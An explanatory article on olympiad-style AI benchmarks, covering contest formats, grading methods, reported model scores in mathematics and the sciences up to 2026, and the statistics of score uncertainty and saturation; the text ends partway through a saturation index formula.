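# Do Olympiad-Style Benchmarks Measure Scientific Reasoning, and How Far Are They Saturated?

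## What is an olympiad-style benchmark, and how is it scored?

An olympiad-style benchmark tests AI systems on problems from school and university competitions, or on new problems in the same style. The competitions cover mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and the best known are the international olympiads, which secondary-school students enter in national teams. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn to continue a text by training on very large amounts of it. They now usually write out a long chain of working before they answer. Developers and researchers report the scores as evidence that a model can reason about mathematics or science. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what the contest required, what the model saw and who marked the answers, but these details are rarely reported alongside a headline score.

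### The contests

Mathematics contests differ most in what students submit. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), students submit only a number for each question. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites the best scorers from two easier contests and gives them three hours to answer 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Under the rules of the MAA (2008), students got no partial credit for their working and lost no points for a wrong answer. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, though a student who can work out the answer's rough size or last digit has better odds. The MAA sets two versions a year, which together give a benchmark 30 problems.

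The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is harder but also uses short answers in its individual tests. According to HMMT's *Testing Information*, the February tournament has separate tests in algebra, geometry and combinatorics, each with ten problems in 50 minutes. The organisers rate the easiest problems at the middle of the AIME's range and the hardest at the level of a national olympiad. Teams also work together on a proof round.

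The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) require contestants to write proofs. Both have six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), countries propose problems that no other competition has used, and a jury of team leaders chooses six from a confidential shortlist and approves the marking schemes. Each contestant's team leaders and coordinators from the host country then assess the script independently before meeting to agree on the score.

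The Putnam is a mathematics competition for university students in North America. Northwestern University's *Putnam Competition* (2025) describes twelve problems worth ten points each, split across two three-hour sessions, and Virginia Tech (2026) describes all twelve as proof problems. The MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports that 4,335 students took part, with a top score of 110 out of 120, an average of about 10 and a median of 2. Comparisons with "the typical contestant" therefore need care, because a model that scored 20 points would beat most contestants and still be far below the winners.

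A large part of a science olympiad is laboratory work. The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) awards 30 marks for a five-hour theory paper of three problems and 20 for a five-hour experimental paper, according to its *Statutes of the International Physics Olympiads*. The *Appendix to the Statutes of the International Physics Olympiads* (2015) advises examiners to test creativity and understanding "rather than testing mathematical virtuosity or speed of working", and to leave part of the experimental procedure for the student to devise.

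The International Chemistry Olympiad (IChO) likewise has a five-hour practical and a five-hour theory exam, according to the IChO's *Exam Information* for 2026. The International Biology Olympiad (IBO) relies more on questions with a fixed answer key. When it was held in Aarhus, students sat four 90-minute practicals and two three-hour theory papers with 98 multiple true/false questions, according to Aarhus University. The IBO's organisers acknowledge that their older exams mostly rewarded memorised facts, and describe the modern ones as tests of practical skill, biological insight and problem solving. AI benchmarks normally use only the theory papers.

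### Why developers turned to contests

Earlier tests had become too easy. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, both date from 2021 and were for a time the standard measures of mathematical ability in language models. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) counted both as largely saturated in *MathArena*. MATH already consisted of contest problems, so the move to olympiads raised the difficulty more than it changed the kind of problem.

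OlympiadBench (He et al., 2024) contains 8,952 problems in mathematics and physics. OlympicArena (Huang, Wang et al., 2024) widened the range to seven subjects, with 11,163 problems from 62 contests. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, got 39.97% of them right. Huang, Wang and colleagues argued that olympiad problems are ideal for testing reasoning because they are complex and cut across disciplines. To show that their set demanded more reasoning than older tests, they had another model, GPT-4V, sort problems into knowledge recall, concept application and reasoning, and checked its labels by hand. The labels are only modest support for this claim, because they describe the problem, and a model may reach the answer by a different route than the labeller expected.

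Past papers have also been on the internet for years, so models may have trained on them. Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena to address this problem. They tested models on contests from 2025, within hours or days of each one where they could, and put a warning on the public leaderboard beside any model released after the contest. Committees of specialists write and vet new contest problems every year, so new material costs a benchmark's builders almost nothing. By contrast, Humanity's Last Exam, a private collection of very hard questions in dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

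Contests also come with human results. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of thirteen recent physics, chemistry and biology exam papers, could compare each model's score with the 2025 IPhO theory marks, where gold began at 23.4 out of 30 and the best student scored 29.2. Few other tests have a scale that newspaper readers understand at once, which probably helps explain why "gold medal" became such a common way to report AI progress.

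### From exam paper to benchmark

Exam papers are PDFs made for people to read, and turning one into a test for models involves choices that affect the score. ScienceArena first collected the official problems, figures, answers, solutions and marking schemes. The team used software to extract the text, then sorted it into fields for the question, official answer, rubric, maximum score and release date. Olympiad medalists then checked the wording, figures and point totals. MathArena was easier to prepare because its problems are mostly text, but its team also checked every problem by hand for typing errors.

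Benchmark designers must also decide how to present figures, because some models accept images and others only text. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving 12 models 12 sub-questions that depend on a figure, four times each, under different conditions. On average, the models earned 72.75% of the marks with the original image, 71.73% with a careful written description, and 49.85% with no visual information. But in chemistry, where an answer can depend on exactly how a molecule is drawn, they scored about five percentage points higher with the image than with the description. A description may also make a question easier, since reading the graph is sometimes the hard part.

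Benchmark builders must also decide how to present problems with several parts. A physics problem may have ten linked parts, and a model can receive them all at once or one at a time with its earlier answers still visible. Zhao and colleagues tried both formats with four models on four exams, and the models scored higher with the part-by-part format in all 16 comparisons. On the IPhO paper, this change alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 20.80 to 25.63 out of 30. Students get the whole paper from the start, so neither format is obviously the fair one.

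Scores also depend on how answers are sampled. Language models produce a somewhat different answer on each run, so Balunovic and colleagues took four answers to every short-answer problem and averaged the results. For the 2025 IMO, they had the model write 32 proofs of each problem, judge them against one another in a knockout tournament and submit the winner. GPT-5 came first with 38% of the marks. One of the human judges looked at a sample of the unselected proofs and estimated that without the tournament the models' scores would have dropped below 10%. That estimate was informal and based on a partial reading, but it suggests that a contest score describes a model together with a procedure for using it. That procedure includes the tools a model may use. On Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, MathArena's builders let the models run code up to 20 times per problem,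 whereas IMO contestants are not allowed calculators.

### Three ways of marking

Final-answer grading marks only the last number or expression and ignores the argument that led to it. It takes little work and, when the answer is a whole number, rarely leads to disputes. More complicated answers need software that can recognise the same quantity in different notations, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. In MathArena, a program converts each answer into a standard algebraic form and compares it with the answer key. An LLM judge (a language model that marks another model's answers) makes the same comparison separately, and a person reviews the cases where the two disagree.

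Rubric grading means marking the written solution step by step against a list of points, with partial credit. It can give very different results from final-answer grading. Suppose the problem is to find the largest whole number that divides n⁵ − n for every positive whole number n. The answer is 30. One solver calculates n⁵ − n for n = 2, 3 and 4, gets 30, 240 and 1,020, notices that 30 divides all three, and guesses 30. Another solver proves that 2, 3 and 5 each divide n⁵ − n for every n, but forgets the 2 when multiplying them and writes 15. Final-answer grading gives the first solver full marks and the second none, even though the second solver's proof is nearly complete.

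An examiner with a seven-point rubric might give one point for observing that n = 2 yields 30, so no larger number can work. Proving that 6 always divides the expression could earn two more, and this follows because the expression has a factor of (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. Proving that 5 always divides it might earn three points, and combining the two results to reach 30 might earn the last one. Under this rubric, the solver who guessed earns at most one point, and the solver who slipped at the end earns five.

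Marking with rubrics is expensive because it takes people qualified to apply them. Contests often keep their marking schemes private, so Balunovic and colleagues had experts write one for each proof problem, and two judges then marked every anonymised solution. They could afford this only for a few contests. Zhao and colleagues instead used an LLM judge, which received the official solution, the rubric and the model's answer. To check it, they had pairs of olympiad gold medalists mark five models' work on the 2025 IPhO and IChO exams. Two versions of the judge, both Google Gemini models, came within one point of the medalists' total for every model on both exams. This is encouraging, but the team had used the medalists' comments to adjust the judge, so agreement would probably be somewhat looser on an exam not used in the tuning. The biology exam needed no judge because the IBO's true/false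 items have an answer key.

Machine-checked proof removes the marker's discretion. The solver writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle, and a program checks every step against the rules of logic. For the problem above, the formal statement would be that 30 divides n⁵ − n for every n and that no larger number does. The program accepts or rejects the whole proof, so a solution with one gap normally scores zero. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. miniF2F and PutnamBench are among several collections of contest problems in this form. Balunovic and colleagues objected in 2025 that such tests make little use of a model's skill in ordinary language and can fail a model for bad formal code when its mathematics is sound. The method also suits mathematics much better than the other sciences, where an answer often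 depends on an approximation or a graph reading.

### What the dispute is about

Scientific reasoning here means working out what is true of a scientific question from principles and evidence, including choosing the question, model and test. Exam technique is skill that raises exam scores but helps little outside exams, such as guessing an answer's form or recognising a standard problem type. In psychological testing, construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well its scores forecast later performance on the work that matters. A test can have one without much of the other. For example, a vocabulary quiz might forecast success in a laboratory because well-read students do well at both, without measuring anything done in a laboratory.

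Contamination and saturation are more specific to AI. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test problems or close copies of them, which can let the model recall an answer instead of reasoning to it. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) used a looser threshold, a score of at least 80%, and found that 27 of the 52 benchmarks in reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reached it. This count is best read as an early warning, because a test at 80% may still separate good models from better ones. The paper also found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it.

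The best systems now score at or near full marks on many contests, but people disagree about what those scores measure. Some say they measure reasoning, because the problems are new and take many steps, and because an expert reads the whole argument in the proof contests. Others say they mainly measure exam technique, because every contest problem has a solution that its author already knows, draws on a limited syllabus and tends to resemble earlier problems, all of which favours a system trained on decades of past papers. A third group accepts that the scores measured something real but says they no longer separate the best systems. This last claim is compatible with either of the others, because a test could have measured reasoning well in 2024 and still be useless for ranking the models of 2026.

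## How close are AI systems to full marks?

By July 2026, the best AI systems had scored full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad, come within half a mark of the maximum on the theory paper of the physics olympiad, and far outscored the best student in biology. They were furthest from full marks in chemistry. The marking procedures differed, however. Contest juries marked some of the papers, developers marked others themselves, and a language model marked most of the science exams.

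### Mathematics

Models mastered the short-answer contests first. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues found that the leading models outscored the top 1% of human entrants. The MathArena team's follow-up paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), reported a score of 97% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. In June, Doroshenko (2026), writing in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded AIME 2026 scores of 100% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 99.17% for GPT-5.4. With four attempts at each of the 30 problems, 99.17% is one wrong answer in 120. GPT-5.4 also scored higher than its successor, GPT-5.5, so the last two or three points are probably a poor measure of ability.

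Proof contests took about a year longer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USAMO, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model wrote four solutions to each of the six problems. Two of four judges marked each solution, and all four had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 each averaged 2.0 points out of 42, just under 5%, and OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2. Seven of the eleven models finished below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points, and a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6, nearly all from the two easiest problems. Sources differ on the best score at the time. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems became public, while *Beyond Benchmarks* gives just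 under 5% for the best model released before the contest.

On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, about 40 of 42 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. Other leading models scored much lower, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%. A jury of language models marked the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. This review changed the totals by less than one percentage point for the three models with scores reported both before and after it. GPT-5.5 came out the month after the contest and could in principle have trained on published solutions. This is much less likely for GPT-5.4, which came out in the same month as the contest, so its score is the safer measure of a year's progress.

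The jury of the December 2025 Putnam contest marked six complete sets of AI solutions, knowing that language models had written them. The best set came from DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, running inside a scaffold (software that organises a model's repeated attempts at a problem). It scored 86%, or about 103 points out of 120, which would have placed it among the top three students but below the winner's 110.

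### Official, company and private results at the IMO

AI systems went from silver level to full marks at the IMO in two years. In 2024, Google's system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But according to the programmer Simon Willison, it needed up to three days for some problems, while the students had nine hours for all six, and people first had to translate the problems into a form it could use.

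In 2025 the IMO coordinated officially with AI developers for the first time, and its judges certified the results of those that took part, according to The Express Tribune. Google DeepMind entered a version of its Gemini model, which solved five problems within the time limit and without the translation step. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its score of 35 out of 42, Dawn reported. Five students scored 42 that year. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result, but it had worked on the published problems separately. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* noted that the IMO could not verify OpenAI's result because the company had not entered. The same article reported that 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold medals.

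An "official" result meant less in 2025 than the term may suggest. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, there were no formal agreement or rules on AI participation, and nobody had spelled out what certification would involve. One concern was transparency, because the IMO publishes students' marks even when they score zero on a problem. The 35 points also came from an experimental system, and publicly available models did far worse on the same problems. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* treated the gold medal as roughly what observers expected from earlier results.

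The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai, The Standard reported. Seven of the 666 students who competed also got full marks. Developers received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade any human help and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions.

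Anthropic described its own test in more detail. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model worked without tools and wrote four independent proofs of each problem. A language model drafted a rubric for each problem, and Anthropic's staff checked it against published solutions. Three models then judged each proof separately, and a proof counted as correct only if all three accepted it. All 24 proofs passed, though one needed a second try at a lower effort setting because the first exceeded the length limit. Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, which would be a weakness without other checks, but human experts also marked one proof of each problem, chosen in advance, and gave every one 7 out of 7. The model's training data ended in May, two months before the contest.

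In 2025, GPT-5 scored 38% after picking its best proof from 32. A year later, Opus 5 got every proof right without this selection step.

Private tests gave similar results. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, tested eight models and had the proofs graded blind (*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*). DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, scored 30, one point above the cutoff for gold. Its run cost 12 cents, about 1/140 of the cost of the same test with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

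None of these tests is ideal alone, because companies with poor results had little reason to publish them and the private testers chose their own graders. But the organisers' marking, Anthropic's outside check and the private tests all support the same conclusion, and lenient marking would not easily explain so many perfect scores.

### The German Physics Olympiad study

Physics scores started similarly low, with the best model earning 10.7% of the available physics marks on OlympiadBench in 2024. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025) compared two OpenAI models with real contestants. The study used six of the 105 problems from the German Physics Olympiads of 2022 to 2024, all on mechanics and needing almost no figures. GPT-4o attempted each problem 20 times under each of four prompt styles, and o1-preview,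 OpenAI's first reasoning model, attempted each 20 times under one style. A physics graduate student marked all 600 solutions with the official schemes, and a physics teacher independently marked a tenth of them.

GPT-4o and o1-preview both scored higher than the average contestant. The study measured the gap with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. GPT-4o's lead was 0.87 to 1.25, depending on the prompt, and o1-preview's was 2.28.

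The size of that lead is hard to interpret. No student took this six-problem test, so the team built artificial totals by adding up one randomly chosen student's mark for each problem. Many of those marks came from timed exams in which students may have skipped the problem. Most of the problems had also been online before the models' training data ended.

In a problem about a helicopter on Mars, o1-preview scored 9 out of 10 in all 20 attempts, while some students scored 10. The models usually lost the last point by assuming a relationship for the gas the rotor pushes down that the marking scheme required them to justify. In a problem about a capsizing iceberg, neither model accounted for the energy of the displaced water in any solution.

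### ScienceArena

The broadest set of science results comes from ScienceArena, which Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026. Five of its thirteen contests are international olympiads: physics and chemistry for 2025 and 2026, and biology for 2023. The others are Asian, European and Nordic-Baltic physics contests and national contests from the United States, China and India. The team tested fourteen models released between December 2025 and May 2026. The models received the physics and chemistry problems one part at a time, and an LLM judge graded the answers using the rubrics. Average scores across all thirteen contests ranged from 62.7% for MiniMax M2.7 to 88.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

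Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest score of any model on the three exams with human marks for comparison. On the IPhO 2025 theory paper it got 29.45 out of 30, against 29.2 for the best student. On IBO 2023 it got 431 out of 453, against 395.4 for the best student, and six other models also beat that student. But on IChO 2025 it got 48.95 out of 60, which was far above the gold threshold of 36.6 but about eight points below the best student's 57.1.

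The quarter-point lead in physics is too small to mean much. When the same team compared ways of presenting the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27.30 on the IPhO with the same part-by-part format. The model seems to perform about as well on theory as the very best students.

Most of these models came out months after the 2025 exam papers became public, so they may have trained on them. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception with the clearest dates. Google released its stable version on 17 June 2025, before the two theory exams on 10 and 21 July. Olympiad medalists gave its answers 24.1 in physics and 36.71 in chemistry, both just above the gold thresholds. These scores are probably the best estimate of what a public model could do on unseen science exams in mid-2025.

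All fourteen models were released before the 2026 international exams, although the team could not establish exactly which version of each model it was using or when that version's training data ended. Six models shared the top IPhO score of 29.75 out of 30, and one of them, GPT-5.5, got the same total in every repeated run. On the IChO, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 54.91 out of 60, and GPT-5.5 averaged 54.84 over repeated runs. Some of the remaining difference depends on the marker. Six LLM judges gave the same set of Gemini 3.5 Flash's chemistry answers averages between 54.4 and 57.1. The paper has no student marks for 2026, and its medal symbols for that year's chemistry exam use the 2025 thresholds, which may be too high or too low for the 2026 exam.

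Models fell further short of full marks on the less famous contests. Four models scored 150 out of 150 on the 2026 US physics olympiad, but model scores on the 2025 European one ranged from 8.2 to 23.6 out of 30. The best result was 59.2 out of 72 on the Nordic-Baltic physics paper and 72.28 out of 100 on the final of the Chinese chemistry olympiad. Physics olympiads as a whole are therefore less saturated than the IPhO scores suggest.

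### Where models still lose marks

Zhao and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions by subfield, then pooled the marks of all the models they tested. The percentages therefore describe a typical recent model, and the best models lose fewer marks.

Models did worst by far on stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space, earning 34.7% of the marks, compared with 56.8% on the chemistry of metal compounds and 86.6% on analysing substances from their spectra. One IChO 2025 question asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to complete a diagram of an aldol reaction, a standard way of joining two carbon compounds, and draw the product. It explained the general reaction fluently but attached groups of atoms in the wrong places, scoring 0 out of 15 for the diagram and 0 out of 4 for the product.

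The answer format may account for part of this loss. Students draw molecules, but these models had to describe them in words, and the medalists who marked earlier answers often gave no credit when a description did not identify a single structure. This is a fair way to mark a chemistry exam, but it makes chemical mistakes hard to distinguish from poor descriptions.

Models also score lower on questions with figures, mainly in chemistry, where they earned 63.3% on questions that depend on visual information and 83.1% on the rest. The gap in physics was about two points, 77.6% against 79.7%. Questions with figures may also be harder for other reasons, so these differences do not isolate the effect of the figures.

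Models show a similar weakness in mathematics. Kangaroo is a multiple-choice contest with many problems about shapes and pictures, and people find it much easier than the AIME. GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on the 2025 Kangaroo papers, slightly less than on the AIME. In the June results that Doroshenko collected, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 100% on the papers for levels 11–12 but 96.67% on those for younger pupils at levels 7–8. *Beyond Benchmarks* suggests that models turn a picture into words even where a person would solve the problem by looking.

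In physics, AI systems lost the most marks through errors made early in a long problem. GPT-5 wrote detailed equations for one mechanical system in the 2025 IPhO but missed that the total force stays constant, and it scored zero on two linked parts. In another problem, it got the theory right and found the correct curve on a graph, but it read the wrong point and scored 0.3 out of 0.5.

Biology scores were highest for biochemistry, at 91.4%, and lowest for interpreting experimental data, at 64.3%. The second figure is very uncertain because it rests on 14 graded answers, which could be fourteen models' answers to a single question. Individual cases support it to some extent. On an item about how nutrients affect *Symbiodinium*, a single-celled alga, six strong models judged on average only 2.83 of five statements correctly. They often saw that the algae's growth had changed but misread which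 nutrients had altered the proportions of the life stages. On a question about how guppies choose mates, several models matched two of four experiments to the wrong hypotheses because they confused what each experiment controlled for. These errors in reasoning about evidence matter more for the wider dispute than forgotten facts would.

### Why the science columns are hard to compare

ScienceArena's main table lists all thirteen contests together, but the input format varied across contests and models. For nine contests, every model got only text, with written descriptions in place of figures. For the other four, all from 2026, the eight models that accept images got the original question pages, and the other six got a text version.

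Scores from different years are hard to compare. GPT-5.5 scored 22.08 on IPhO 2025 and 29.75 on IPhO 2026, but the exam and the form of input were different. The marking also changed, because the team used a stricter procedure for the 2026 contests and let the judge see the original pages. Image input cannot explain the whole increase, since the six text-only models improved as well. MiniMax M2.7, for example, went from 19.64 to 27.00. The 2026 exam may have been easier for models, or the new marking may have been more favourable to them.

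The second is between models in the same year. Of the six that scored 29.75 on IPhO 2026, three saw the original figures and three read descriptions of them, which can make a question easier or harder. The software that prepared the descriptions had only the questions for 2026, but for the nine text-only contests it also had the official answers and solutions, so those descriptions could have drawn attention to the features that mattered. Comparisons are safest between models that received the same input for the same contest.

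### Best scores and room left

The science rows below cover theory papers only, and "room left" is the share of the maximum that the best system did not earn.

| Contest | Best AI score | Marked by | Human reference | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 100% (Claude Opus 4.8) | Answer key | Models passed the top 1% of entrants in 2025 | None |
| HMMT February 2026 | 97% (GPT-5.5) | Answer key | Models passed the top 1% of entrants in 2025 | 3% |
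| USAMO 2026 | 98.2% (GPT-5.5) | LLM jury, then people | Not reported | 1.8% |
| Putnam 2025 | 86% (DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale) | Official jury | Best student 110/120 (92%) | 14% |
| IMO 2026 | 42/42 (Huawei, Xiaohongshu) | IMO organisers | 7 of 666 students scored 42; gold from 29 | None |
| IPhO 2025 | 29.45/30 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | LLM judge | Best student 29.2; gold from 23.4 | 1.8% |
| IPhO 2026 | 29.75/30 (six models) | LLM judge | Not reported | 0.8% |
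| European physics 2025 | 23.6/30 (Gemini 3 Flash) | LLM judge | Not reported | 21% |
| IChO 2025 | 48.95/60 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | LLM judge | Best student 57.1; gold from 36.6 | 18% |
| IChO 2026 | About 55/60 (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5) | LLM judge | Not reported | About 8% |
| Chinese chemistry 2025 | 72.28/100 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | LLM judge | Not reported | 28% |
| IBO 2023 | 431/453 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Answer key | Best student 395.4; gold from 354.7 | 5% |

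## What can a test still show when scores near the maximum?

The leading models are now often only a point or two apart on tests with six to a few dozen questions. Whether such a gap is meaningful depends mostly on how many questions the test has and how hard they are for those models. Marking errors also matter, especially as scores rise, because a few errors can change a score by as much as the gap between models.

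### How uncertain a score is

An exam paper is a sample. The people who set the AIME could have written 30 other problems of the same kind, and a model would have scored a little differently on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool and asks how far the score is likely to be from the model's average over the whole pool. The usual measure of this distance is the standard error. For a model that gets a share s of n independent questions right, it is

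standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The term s(1 − s) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. It is largest when s is one half, where the result is hardest to predict, and falls to zero when the model is always right. Averaging over n questions divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is in the same units as the score. About 95% of the time, the score is within 1.96 standard errors of the true average.

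A score of 97% on 30 AIME questions has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 91% to 103%. The upper end is impossible because the standard error formula is only rough near the maximum. At 100% it fails, giving a standard error of zero. A direct calculation works better for a perfect score. If a model gets 95% of AIME problems right and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of getting all 30 right. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a model almost never fails on AIME problems.

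The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. For scores of 97% and 98% on n questions, this is √((0.0291 + 0.0196)/n). The one-point gap is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 times this standard error, which requires about 1,900 questions, or more than sixty years of AIME papers. Even with that many questions, a true one-point difference would reach significance only about half the time, and an 80% chance would take about 3,800 questions. A single run on 30 questions can separate a model at 97% only from models at about 82% or below.

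Comparing two models takes fewer questions when both answer the same ones. Most of the uncertainty in a score comes from questions that are easy or hard for everybody, and this part cancels out in a question-by-question comparison. The number of questions needed then depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If the better model alone solves 2% of the questions and the other alone solves 1%, they disagree on 3%, and about 1,150 questions are enough to establish the one-point gap. In the best case, the better model solves everything the other does and another 1%. About 600 questions would then produce six disagreements, all favoring the better model, which would be convincing just as six heads in a row would cast doubt on a coin. A single answer separated Claude Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.4 on AIME 2026, which is far too little evidence to show that either model is better.

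Repeated runs make a score more precise, but only up to a point. Miller splits the uncertainty into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the model's varying answers to the same question, and more runs shrink only the second part. If question difficulty is spread evenly, four runs per question halve the variance of the score compared with one run, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the variation between runs is usually the larger part, so averaging several runs is often the cheapest way to improve precision.

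The MathArena team calculates its 95% intervals as if each of a model's four answers to a problem were an answer to a separate problem. For a score of 97% on the AIME, the margin is about three points either way. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the team checked the method by simulating repeat runs on the same problems, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. The intervals are therefore a good guide to how much a score would change if the model took the same exam again. They are a weaker guide to its score on next year's exam because, as Miller points out, four answers to the same problem can't be counted as four separate problems.

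When several questions share a text or set-up, a model that misunderstands it may get them all wrong, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An IPhO theory paper has dozens of marks but only three problems, and an early mistake can carry through the linked parts. The uncertainty in its score is therefore probably much larger than if each mark were independent, and closer to that of a very short test.

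These calculations are decades old, but *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for them, reports that most evaluation results still come without error bars. The error bars that researchers do report may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation procedures understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.

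### Why easy questions reveal little

Adding questions helps less if the models find nearly all of them easy. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this precise by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

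Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. As ability rises further above difficulty, P approaches 1 and the curve flattens.

A question is informative if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of a right answer. The slope of the curve is a × P(1 − P). Statisticians square this slope and divide it by the variance of the answer, P(1 − P), which gives the question's information:

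information = a² × P(1 − P)

At P = 0.5, the information is 0.25a². At P = 0.97, it is 0.029a², about a ninth as much, so it would take about nine such questions to learn as much about a model's ability as from one question it has an even chance of solving. At P = 0.99, it would take about 25.

This is why a test that works well for weak models can work badly for strong ones. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the share of benchmark questions that provide almost no information is highest at the two ends of the ability range, and the strongest models are at the top end. One remedy is adaptive testing, in which a program estimates the model's ability after each answer and then picks the most informative question for that level. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describe versions for AI. Adaptive testing saves time and money when the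 available questions vary widely in difficulty, but it cannot help if even the hardest ones are easy for the model.

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the formula above puts all models in a single order, so that the stronger of two models has the better chance on every question. This is a simplification, because real models are weak at particular tasks, such as reading diagrams. Once a model solves nearly everything else, these weaknesses may cause most of its remaining errors, and two models with equal scores may fail on quite different kinds of question. The MathArena team uses the same formula to fill in missing results for its overall ranking. When the team left out one family of benchmarks at a time, nine of the top ten models always stayed in the top ten, but one of them moved by five places.

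### The 2025 IMO as a measuring instrument

The 2025 IMO, where AI systems achieved gold-medal results, is a good example of a test with few questions at the right level. Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, Chen rated five of the six between 5 and 25, and the last one 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. Google's and OpenAI's experimental systems both solved the five easier problems and failed on the sixth.

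Burnham argued that this result was almost certain to be uninformative. Google's Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30 that May, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved an IMO problem rated 40 in 2024. The exam could not show whether the new systems could match either result, because it had no problems rated between 25 and 50. In terms of item response theory, all six questions carried little information because the systems were likely to solve five of them and had almost no chance of solving the sixth.

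This argument depends on ratings of how hard the problems are for people, which may not match how hard they are for models. For example, people can solve the problem with the lowest rating, 5, with one geometric observation. None of the publicly available models that MathArena tested solved it, and the two experimental systems needed paragraphs of algebra to replace that observation. The problem therefore separated the experimental systems from the public ones. Burnham also saw progress in reliability, since each experimental system had only one submission and wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap. His conclusion is best read as a claim about the hardest problems that AI could solve at the time, about which the exam provided little information.

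Similarly, the perfect scores of 2026 show that the systems could solve every problem on the exam, but not how much harder the problems could have been before the systems began to fail.

### An index of saturation

Researchers have often called a benchmark saturated once scores pass a fixed level, such as the 80% that Deveci and Ataman used. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML, 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues proposed a measure based on whether the test can still separate the leading models. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, though in both cases the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart. A benchmark is saturated if those scores are also near its ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice. It has stagnated if they are bunched lower, for instance because all current models share a weakness that a later generation might overcome.

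Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

- effective size = n^α, with α = 0.5, which is the square root of the number of questions
- standard error of the gap = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/effective size)
- ratio = (s₁ − s₅)/standard error of the gap
- index = e^(−ratio²)

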